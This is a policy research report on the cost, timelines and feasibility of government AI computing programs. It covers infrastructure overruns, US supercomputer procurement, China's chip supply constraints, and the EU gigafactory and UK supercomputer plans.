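The 2022 IT study didn't use a random sample. Flyvbjerg's team asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. The team makes the plausible but hard-to-prove argument that firms willing to share records are probably better managed, so the true overruns may be worse.

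*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacks Flyvbjerg's 2002 study of 258 transport projects, partly because the sample was unrepresentative. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports Flyvbjerg's reply that he had already acknowledged this in the 2002 paper, and that a later sample of 2,062 projects gave similar results. Flyvbjerg's critics also cited an Australian study of 836 transport projects, 66% of which finished on or under budget.

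Sweden offers a cleaner test. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked every project in the national transport plans, which avoids most of the selection problem. Costs rose by only 7% on average between the go-ahead and completion. They rose much more during planning, including 28% between the early and late planning stages. (Eliasson also works for the agency that manages the projects.)

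Eliasson adds that overruns can happen even when nobody is lying or too optimistic. A government that picks the projects that look cheapest for what they offer will tend to pick those whose costs the planners happened to underestimate.

The Swedish figure of 7% is a poor guide to a state AI program, because nobody has chosen a site or a design for one and every cost estimate is therefore still early.

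### Five projects that ran late

| Project | Early official plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting Super Collider, Texas | $4.4 billion, finished in 1996 | Congress canceled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion; the estimate had passed $11 billion |
| ITER fusion reactor, France | About €5 billion, first operation in 2016 | Over €20 billion; research operation planned for 2034 |
| James Webb Space Telescope | $5.0 billion, launch in 2014 | $9.7 billion; launched in December 2021 |
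| Space Launch System rocket and its ground systems | About $9 billion to develop, launch in 2018 | $3.6 billion over; launched in November 2022 |
| Aurora supercomputer, Illinois | $200 million, running in 2018 | About $500 million for a much faster machine; opened in January 2025 |

The size of an overrun here also depends on the starting estimate. The table measures the Webb telescope against the budget NASA set in 2009. Early estimates put its cost at $1 billion to $3.5 billion, with a launch as early as 2007. The figure for the rocket's overrun comes from *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

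The Aurora supercomputer is the closest precedent for a state AI program. The Energy Department ordered it from Intel in 2015 for Argonne National Laboratory. Intel then dropped the processor planned for the machine, and the department relaunched the project in 2019 with a different design. Argonne installed the last components in mid-2023, according to the University of Chicago, which manages the laboratory. *Aurora's First Year*, published by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, reports that users got access in January 2025. The price rose, but this wasn't a simple overrun, because the final machine was more than five times as fast as the one in the original contract. The seven-year delay is harder to excuse, and it came mainly from relying on chips that didn't exist yet.

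NASA's recent record is better than its famous failures suggest. GAO's *NASA* (2026) found that 15 of the agency's 18 projects in development had no new cost overrun in the past year, and 16 had no new delay. Together the 18 are nearly $4.7 billion over budget, but the Orion crew capsule accounts for almost three-quarters of that. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of 53 projects had caused almost half of all overruns since 2009. A government with many projects can absorb a few large overruns, but a state AI program might be one of them.

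The Energy Department's nuclear construction has gone much worse. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), overruns at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and total delays rose from 9 years to 30. Two buildings at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge accounted for about 80% of the overrun, but seven of the other 14 projects were also on track to exceed their budgets by more than 20%. GAO blames weak management by the contractors who run the sites, poor work by their suppliers, and higher prices. NNSA is also negotiating the data center lease at Savannah River.

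GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the cost of the Department of Energy's ongoing cleanup work has increased by more than $75 billion, and that the department couldn't fully analyze the causes because some of its cost data were inaccurate.

### What the fast projects had in common

The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after the Army took charge. It developed several ways to enrich uranium while also making plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. It began building a huge enrichment plant before engineers had settled on the plant's most important component. In 1944 it had to abandon its first design for a plutonium bomb. The final cost was $2.2 billion, more than four times the roughly $500 million itemized in the plan President Roosevelt approved in December 1942.

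Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, went on its first patrol in November 1960, about four years after the Pentagon approved the program. The Navy had top priority for materials and paid for backup versions of risky components. To save time, it cut open an attack submarine under construction and inserted a missile section. It also accepted a shorter range for the first version.

**Operation Warp Speed** started in May 2020, and regulators authorized the first two Covid-19 vaccines that December. The government backed six candidates and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, knowing it might have to throw doses away. It used contracts that avoided many of the usual procurement rules, and priority ratings helped companies get supplies. The program still missed its target of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released about 64 million by the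 end of that month.

All three had priority over other buyers, tried several approaches at once, and accepted waste in order to move faster. None of them is a good example of staying on budget. An AI program that did the same would fund at least two laboratories with different methods. A second laboratory with the research and training capacity of a leading one would add $18 billion to $26 billion a year in computing costs alone. Congress would also have to tolerate expensive failures, which is easier in a war or a pandemic.

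These projects are famous because they worked. The United States also spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, with two companies developing rival engines. President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

### Five years to buy a supercomputer

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, shows how long a federal computer purchase takes when it goes fairly well.

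| Step | Date | Time since request |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | April 2018 | — |
| Department announces the contract | May 2019 | 13 months |
| Cabinets arrive | Second half of 2021 | About 40 months |
| First to pass a billion billion operations a second on the standard test | May 2022 | 49 months |
| Full opening to researchers | April 2023 | 60 months |

The work began even earlier. The Energy Department requires large projects to pass five "critical decisions", starting with proof that the department needs the project and ending with approval to operate. In 2017 the department gave six companies $258 million to develop technology for such machines. After the request for bids, its laboratories compared the offers and negotiated a contract, and Oak Ridge removed an older supercomputer and upgraded the building's power and cooling.

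The Frontier supercomputer arrived roughly when the Department of Energy had planned. Much of the five years was spent waiting for AMD to develop the processors, so simpler paperwork would have saved only part of that time. In March 2025 the energy secretary ordered fewer independent reviews for projects costing $300 million to $1 billion, but the rule change was on hold a year later, according to GAO's *Department of Energy*. A gigawatt data center would cost far more than $1 billion, so the change wouldn't help it.

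The department has since tried a faster method. In October 2025 it announced Lux, an AI cluster at Oak Ridge with AMD chips, planned for early 2026. Argonne planned Equinox, a system of 10,000 Nvidia chips, for the first half of 2026. Both were to use chips that the companies already sold. The companies would pay much of the cost in return for a share of the computing, which let the department avoid a conventional purchase but left it with less capacity. In the same October announcement, the department included Discovery, a more conventional supercomputer that it expected to receive in 2028 and open in 2029.

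xAI was faster still. Its first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, took 122 days to build in 2024 and had 100,000 Nvidia H100s, more than twice as many processors as Frontier. xAI doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. The company started with an empty factory and used chips that were already in production. It brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them before the county had issued a permit, which led to a long dispute with residents and environmental groups.

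A federal agency could copy some of this by using an existing building and buying chips already on the market, but it would have a much harder time skipping competitive bidding or running turbines without a permit. Colossus also began at around 150 megawatts, and a gigawatt site would face the longer waits for power equipment described earlier.

### Why delay costs more here than in a tunnel

If a rail tunnel opens two years late, the public loses two years of service, but the tunnel can still carry as many trains as planned. A data center that opens late can have much less computing power than the same money would buy by then.

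Suppose a government fixes the price and model of its chips now and installs them *t* years late. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, as Berg and Ho assume, then compared with new chips bought at installation the government loses:

1 − 1.3^−*t*

After one year, the loss is 23%. After two years it is 1 − 1/1.69, or 41%, and after four it is 65%.

A leading laboratory's research and training capacity needs $60 billion to $72 billion of servers and networking. A two-year delay would waste $25 billion to $30 billion of that, since the program would have to spend 69% more on old chips to match the capacity of new ones. That 69% is almost as large as the average IT overrun, but the loss wouldn't appear in the accounts, because the program could still report that it had bought every chip at the agreed price.

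The trend isn't guaranteed to continue. Strong demand raised rental prices for AI chips by about 30% in early 2026, and in a shortage like that, an early buyer can end up better off.

The government could reserve a share of the chip manufacturer's output and choose the newest model at delivery. This would be better than waiting to order chips until the building and its power supply are nearly ready, which is risky when suppliers have sold their output years ahead. The seller would probably charge extra, but the government could afford to pay quite a lot to avoid a 41% loss.

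### Which past projects does a data center program resemble?

Flyvbjerg recommends "reference class forecasting", in which planners base a new project's budget on the results of similar past projects. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui call the method a gross oversimplification, while Flyvbjerg cites a dozen independent evaluations that favor it. For an AI program, the harder question is which past projects count as similar. The table applies five average overruns to the estimate of $80 billion to $115 billion for research and training capacity.

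| If the program overran like | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Solar farms | $81–116 billion |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | $94–136 billion |
| Buildings | $126–182 billion |
| IT projects | $138–199 billion |
| Nuclear power plants | $176–253 billion |

The choice of which past projects to compare the program with can more than double its estimated budget. It also changes the estimated risk of a large overrun, since one solar farm in 40 goes more than 50% over budget, compared with over half of nuclear plants.

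A data center is built by repeating one basic unit, the server rack, so it looks more like a solar farm than a nuclear reactor. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou argue that projects built this way are safer, and they found an average overrun of 12% for solar, wind, transmission and pipelines, compared with 54% for everything else. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose those four types after seeing that they had the smallest overruns, and more than half of the other projects were IT. The basic idea is still sensible, because a builder who has installed 1,000 racks has already met most of the problems that will come up with the next 1,000.

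A reasonable approach is to apply a separate overrun rate to each part of a data center. For a one-gigawatt site, the 12% overrun would apply to $24 billion of servers and networking, the 58% overrun for buildings to $8 billion of buildings and cooling, and the 18% overrun for fossil-fuel plants to $6 billion of power equipment. This raises the total by 23%, from $38 billion to about $47 billion. With the same percentage increase, research and training capacity would cost $98 billion to $141 billion.

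Private data centers suggest that even this could be optimistic. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a Michigan campus was priced at $7 billion when its developer announced it in 2025 and at $16 billion when the developer announced financing in April 2026. The developer didn't explain the increase, which may partly reflect changes to the campus. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late. Satellite images suggested that about 40% of AI sites under construction could be behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, though the companies denied it.

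In Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*, Atif Ansar, who has written with Flyvbjerg, blames poor estimates more than power or supplies. He now sells scheduling software, so he has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, and there are in fact long queues for turbines and transformers.

A government could easily make its site riskier by changing the standard design. Extra security for classified work, custom cooling or a custom chip would each make the project more like the uranium buildings at Oak Ridge. If speed matters most, the government should copy a commercial data center as closely as its security rules allow.

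The research carries a different kind of risk from the construction, closer to that of aerospace or a large software project. A laboratory can keep to its yearly budget and still produce a weak model, or produce a good one a year late, and adding 23% to the construction budget does not reduce that risk.

Unlike most of the troubled projects, a data center campus can be useful when only half of it is built, because the finished half can still train models. The canceled Superconducting Super Collider left Texas with more than 14 miles of tunnel that could not be used for physics. A government that built data centers one gigawatt at a time could stop after any gigawatt and rent out the finished capacity.

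## Could China pay for and equip a state AGI program?

China could probably pay for a state AGI program, but it could not get enough chips to keep up with the leading American laboratories this decade without much more foreign hardware. Each year, Chinese factories make a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia sells, mainly because they lack advanced memory. Electricity would be a much smaller problem than it is in the United States.

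### Could the government raise the money?

China planned to spend 29.7 trillion yuan in its 2025 budget, or about $4.2 trillion at seven yuan to the dollar. The official deficit was 4% of GDP, but planned new government debt, including special bonds, came to more than 8%.

At US prices, matching a leading laboratory's research and training capacity would cost 560 billion to 805 billion yuan, or 0.4% to 0.6% of China's GDP. The central government planned to sell 1.3 trillion yuan of very long-term special bonds in 2025, so it could borrow that much. Approval would also be easier to get than in Washington, since China's legislature has never voted down a budget.

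Local governments do most of China's public spending, and many are short of money. Their income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. They can offer cheap land and electricity, but a program this large would need money from the central government.

The Chinese state already has several large technology funds, though their announced sizes are mostly long-term targets. The table converts these sizes to dollars at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, assuming 3.5 yuan buys in China what a dollar buys in the United States.

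| Source | Announced size | Market rate | Purchasing power | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan | $49 billion | $98 billion | Bank shareholders have ten years to pay in |
| State venture guidance fund (2025) | 1 trillion yuan | $143 billion | $286 billion | A 20-year target that includes local and private money; about 100 billion yuan is central money |
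| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan | $9 billion | $17 billion | The third chip fund is an investor, so the two overlap |
| Shanghai's computing vouchers (2025) | 0.6 billion yuan | $0.09 billion | $0.17 billion | Pays part of companies' bills for rented computing |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | About 370 billion yuan a year | $52 billion | $105 billion | Capital spending, from plans and recent results |

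The company total combines Alibaba's pledge of 380 billion yuan over three years, ByteDance's plan for about 160 billion in 2026, and Tencent's recent spending of about 80 billion a year. The four largest US technology companies plan to spend 14 times as much this year at market exchange rates, or seven times as much after adjusting for purchasing power.

The Chinese total may be out of date. The same three companies have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

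Adjusting for purchasing power understates the gap for this kind of program, because builders and engineers cost less in China but AI chips don't. By the end of October, a server with eight Nvidia H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there (about $860,000), three times its price a year earlier.

Chinese AI companies also have less revenue to invest. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

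### What happened to earlier chip money

The first national chip fund, which started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, backed some successful companies, including the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. But in 2022 anticorruption investigators opened a case against its head, Ding Wenwu, and looked into several other executives. Zhao Weiguo, who had run the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence in 2025 for embezzlement and other crimes.

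Some local projects were worse. Wuhan Hongxin announced a 128-billion-yuan chip factory, spent about 15 billion, and collapsed without producing a chip. Local governments later rushed to build AI data centers, and Chinese media reported in 2025 that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Idle chips would be a more serious loss for a state AGI program than wasted money, because the government can borrow more yuan but can't easily get more chips.

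### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

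Memory determines which chips Huawei can make:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about a sixth of these chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had also predicted that memory would become Huawei's bottleneck.

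CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch estimates that if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM, it would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to Huawei would raise its output to 11% of Nvidia's, at a cost of more than $40 billion. In an optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

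SMIC, which makes the processors, is the other limit. US export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It also has to manage a high cost from defects. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of flawless dies (the individual pieces of silicon) is:

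share = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of the 6.65 cm² dies made for the older Ascend 910C would be flawless, compared with 45% of the 4 cm² dies made for the 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason. The drawback is that a 950 does only half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts a 910C as about 0.77 of an H100.

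Supply, rather than demand, is limiting Huawei's AI chip sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a forecast that the company's AI chip revenue will rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion this year. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand.

Other Chinese chip designers, led by Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu, add much less than Huawei. They account for 204,000 of the about 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips to date, according to ChinaTalk. If their share stays the same this year, total Chinese output will be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. These companies also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory.

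### Both governments restrict imports

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then made weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the US government later restricted those too. In 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, an older but still powerful chip, and in January 2026 officials began reviewing applications case by case. They approved ten Chinese buyers.

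The Chinese government then restricted the imports. It told companies they could buy limited quantities for training and should use Chinese chips to run their models. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stockpile has about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year.

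That number comes from two unnamed people and is hard to confirm. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be only about 80,000 chips, so the stockpile either built up over a longer period or is smaller than reported. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips and has no current plans to resume.

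In November the United States also tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Until then, a company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains.

That rule could matter more than the H200 dispute. ChinaTalk estimated in the spring that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

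| How China got access | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 0.90 million |
| Legal imports | 0.46 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, or about 9% of ChinaTalk's global figure of 20 million. Epoch similarly finds that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, with 72% in the United States. Google alone holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

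The smuggling figure is the least certain of the estimates for chips inside China. Epoch's median estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records offer some support for large smuggling flows, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

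China's own totals also vary. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the research firm IDC of 1,037 exaFLOPS of 16-bit computing by the end of 2025, or about a million H100s. A Chinese official later gave 1,590 exaFLOPS for the same date. If that figure also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside the country.

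### Matching one American gigawatt

A current Nvidia GB200 rack holds 72 B200 chips and draws about 132 kilowatts. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, so one gigawatt of these racks provides:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 132 kW × 72 × 2.5 ≈ 1.36 million H100-equivalents

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much electricity the same computing would take in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents of older Ascend chips, running on 170 megawatts. A building due in 2028 will use the 950DT and should add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts.

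| To match 1 GW of GB200s | Chips | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Older Ascend chips | 1.8 million, if all were 910Cs | 2.9 GW |
| Ascend 950DT | 2.7 million | 5.0 GW |

The newer chip looks worse here because the comparison counts 8-bit arithmetic. The 950DT is better at moving data to and from memory, which often matters more when people are using a model. The 2028 power figure is also a projection.

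In practice the gap could be wider. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, matching the gigawatt would take 2.3 million 910Cs.

Matching a one-gigawatt American data center would take about a year and a half of Huawei's current chip output. At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 each, 2.7 million of Huawei's 950DT chips would cost $54 billion, more than twice the cost of the American data center's servers and networking.

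Matching a leading laboratory's research and training capacity would take 6.7 million to 8.1 million Huawei 950DT chips, which would cost $135 billion to $160 billion. That is about 0.7% to 0.8% of China's GDP, which the government could afford if it spread the payments over a few years. But Huawei will make only 320,000 of these chips in 2026.

### Where China has the advantage

China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States. It added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 GW in the United States. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their full capacity, so electricity consumption is a better measure. It rose by about 630 terawatt-hours that year, equivalent to 70 GW running constantly. The 5 GW in the example would use 7% of that year's growth.

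Some provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, have offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. The discounts help offset the chips' inefficiency but save little compared with the price of the hardware. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running 5 GW for a year costs about $2.5 billion, less than a twentieth of what the chips would cost.

China doesn't seem to build the data centers themselves much faster. At Horinger, the first building opened 20 months after land clearing began, and Epoch puts the average at about two years from starting a building's shell to nearly full operation. A typical American project takes about as long. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. According to the area's own reporting, about a quarter of its racks are empty, though that could reflect weak demand as well as a lack of chips.

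### Can scale and efficiency make up for weaker chips?

People who think hardware is the main constraint cite problems with software as well as production. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Companies are also willing to pay three times last year's price for an H200 server, which is strong evidence that chips are scarcer than money.

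The more optimistic argument is that China can connect more chips, power them cheaply and train models that need less computing. Huawei plans to ship systems this year that link 8,192 Ascend chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM only one generation behind, while Epoch puts it two behind.

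There is a good case that China could equip a training run for a single strong model. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reports that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size needs about 15,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. That is 30,000 Ascend 950s, or 60,000 if they achieve half the usual utilization, which is 4% of Huawei's output this year.

But a leading laboratory must also run experiments and serve users, and American companies can use efficient methods too. Larger systems help only if the software keeps most communication between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how well this works on its biggest systems.

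A state program could get around part of the shortage by pooling chips. The forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* calculates that Huawei had parts for 1.1 million 910Cs, enough to match OpenAI's Abilene site if combined in one system, but says Huawei would more likely sell them piecemeal. If the government had taken every AI chip in China in the spring, it would have had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. It would also have had to shut down the country's commercial AI services and make many kinds of chips work together.

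### Is there a Chinese AGI project?

There is no good public evidence of a single Chinese state project to build AGI with its own budget, leadership and computing power. Officials support AGI research, including at a Beijing institute founded in 2020, but national policy puts more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. For example, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030.

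The Chinese government coordinates the chip industry closely. In December 2025, Reuters described a secret effort to build the advanced lithography machines that China can't import, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Huawei helped organize the effort, and engineers had a prototype, but it had not yet made working chips.

The import restrictions are some of the best evidence that China is not running a crash AGI program. A government that wanted the most computing power as soon as possible would probably have let those H200s in. China has instead accepted slower growth in computing power now to build up its own chipmakers.

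A smaller secret program could still exist. Enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would fit inside a site like Horinger, and satellite images can't show who is using them or for what. A program with several gigawatts of computing would be much harder to hide.

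## What do the European and British computing programs show?

The European and British programs show that democratic governments can deliver public AI computers costing hundreds of millions, but find it much harder to commit billions. Britain canceled its largest planned supercomputer ten months after choosing a site for it, then revived the project ten months later. The European Union's plan for very large AI sites has grown from €20 billion to about €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of EU money is firmly committed, and none of the sites has chips yet.

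### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body it runs with member states. Since 2024 EuroHPC has also supported "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with staff who help researchers and small companies use it. There are now 19. The EU and the host countries split the cost equally, according to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers.

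This smaller program has produced working machines. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC is still buying supercomputers, and *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) describes a September order for Finland. At the hardware prices in Epoch AI's one-gigawatt estimate, €387 million would pay for about 18 megawatts of computing.

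The gigafactories are the larger plan. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The plan now calls for up to seven sites and about €30 billion, a figure that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated to EU leaders in November 2026. The plan grew by adding sites rather than enlarging them, since the cost per site has stayed between €4 billion and €5 billion.

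The table combines the funding limits from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, with the minimum chip numbers from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money, phase one | Up to €100 million each | Up to €200 million each | €1 billion |
| EU money, phase two | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each | €4 billion |
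| Chips when finished | At least 75,000 each | At least 100,000 each | At least 600,000 |

### How much of the €30 billion is public money?

The EU and member states would provide up to €10 billion, about a third of the money, and private investors the other €20 billion, according to DW (2026). Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for construction directly. The private owners rely on that promise to borrow or invest, much as developers rely on a tenant's lease.

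Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and that member states must at least match those purchases. If the EU spent its full €5 billion at that 17% limit, the infrastructure would cost about €29 billion. The €30 billion therefore looks like a maximum that depends on every site getting the most EU money allowed.

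Only phase one is in the current EU budget. The €4 billion for phase two depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and needs the agreement of every member state. Even if member states match the first €1 billion in full, the total would be only €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure.

Spain and Portugal have pledged €200 million for phase one, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), enough to match the EU's full contribution to one large site. Spain had secured another €50 million for phase two, but matching the EU's full share would take €800 million.

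A state laboratory would also get only part of each site. If governments received computing time in proportion to the money they put in, they would have about a third of it. The other customers could include the American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less. EAIF (2026), an industry group, asked the EU to reserve the capacity for European users, but the tender lets global companies buy large blocks of it. Open Future thinks these companies may be the only customers big enough to make the sites profitable.

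### Deadlines that moved

An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites, according to the European Commission. The proposals were not binding, so they showed little more than interest. In slides prepared that year, EuroHPC JU scheduled the official call for the fourth quarter. But it first needed a change in its legal powers, which EU governments approved in January 2026, and the call did not open until July 30.

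Bids were originally due on November 12. In October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. On November 5, the deadline for the medium sites moved again, to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes this second extension to member states needing more time to finish their budget procedures and commit money.

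EAIF had warned in March that the timetable would be difficult for countries that had already settled their 2026 budgets. Companies do seem willing to take part. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton formed a group in November. The delay came from public budgets, at least for the medium sites.

In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027, with sites starting up within 18 months. If that schedule still holds, the first phase would open in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after the announcement. The medium sites are likely to open even later because of the later deadline.

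### Edinburgh's supercomputer, canceled and revived

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an £800 million supercomputer, with the first part due in 2025. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 canceled it the next month, along with £500 million for other AI computing. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without budgeting for them. The university had already spent £31 million on a building.

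In June 2025 the same Labour government revived the project with up to £750 million. The university's supercomputing center, EPCC (2026), began looking for a supplier in July 2026, almost two years after the cancellation. It expects to name the supplier in early 2027 and open the machine in the first quarter of 2028. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that builders finished the frame of the building's extension in September.

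If computing power per pound improves 1.3-fold a year, the delay means that £750 million in 2028 will buy about twice as much as £800 million would have bought in 2025. But researchers lost up to three years of use. They also face a gap of more than 12 months, because the funding agency decided to close Edinburgh's existing national machine, ARCHER2, before its replacement arrives. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called that decision inexplicable.

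Britain's experience resembles the American gap between authorizations and appropriations. One machine had no funding, so it was easy to cancel when the government changed. A single budget decision brought it back, but the government could not recover the lost time.

### Isambard-AI and the twentyfold plan

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, went much more smoothly. The government chose the site in September 2023, and the full £225 million machine opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It survived the 2024 cuts, probably because its money was already committed and much of the work was under way.

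Isambard-AI is the main machine in the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers and companies time on public AI computers. The government plans to expand this resource twentyfold by 2030. Britain had about 2 exaFLOPS of public AI computing at the start of 2025 and 21 a year later (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second). The government's 2025 roadmap uses 21 as the starting point, so the target is 420 exaFLOPS. Starting from 2 would make the target about 40, and Britain would already be about halfway there.

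The official figures include a speedup from skipping zeros, which doubles a chip's peak speed, so we can't divide them directly by the H100 speed used elsewhere in this report. Twenty times as many chips as Isambard-AI has would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The British government has promised £2 billion for public computing, including about £1 billion for the AI Research Resource and up to £750 million for Edinburgh. The AI Research Resource funding works out to around $13,000 per additional H100-equivalent. Dean forecast a price of $15,000 for 2027, so the target looks affordable if prices keep falling.

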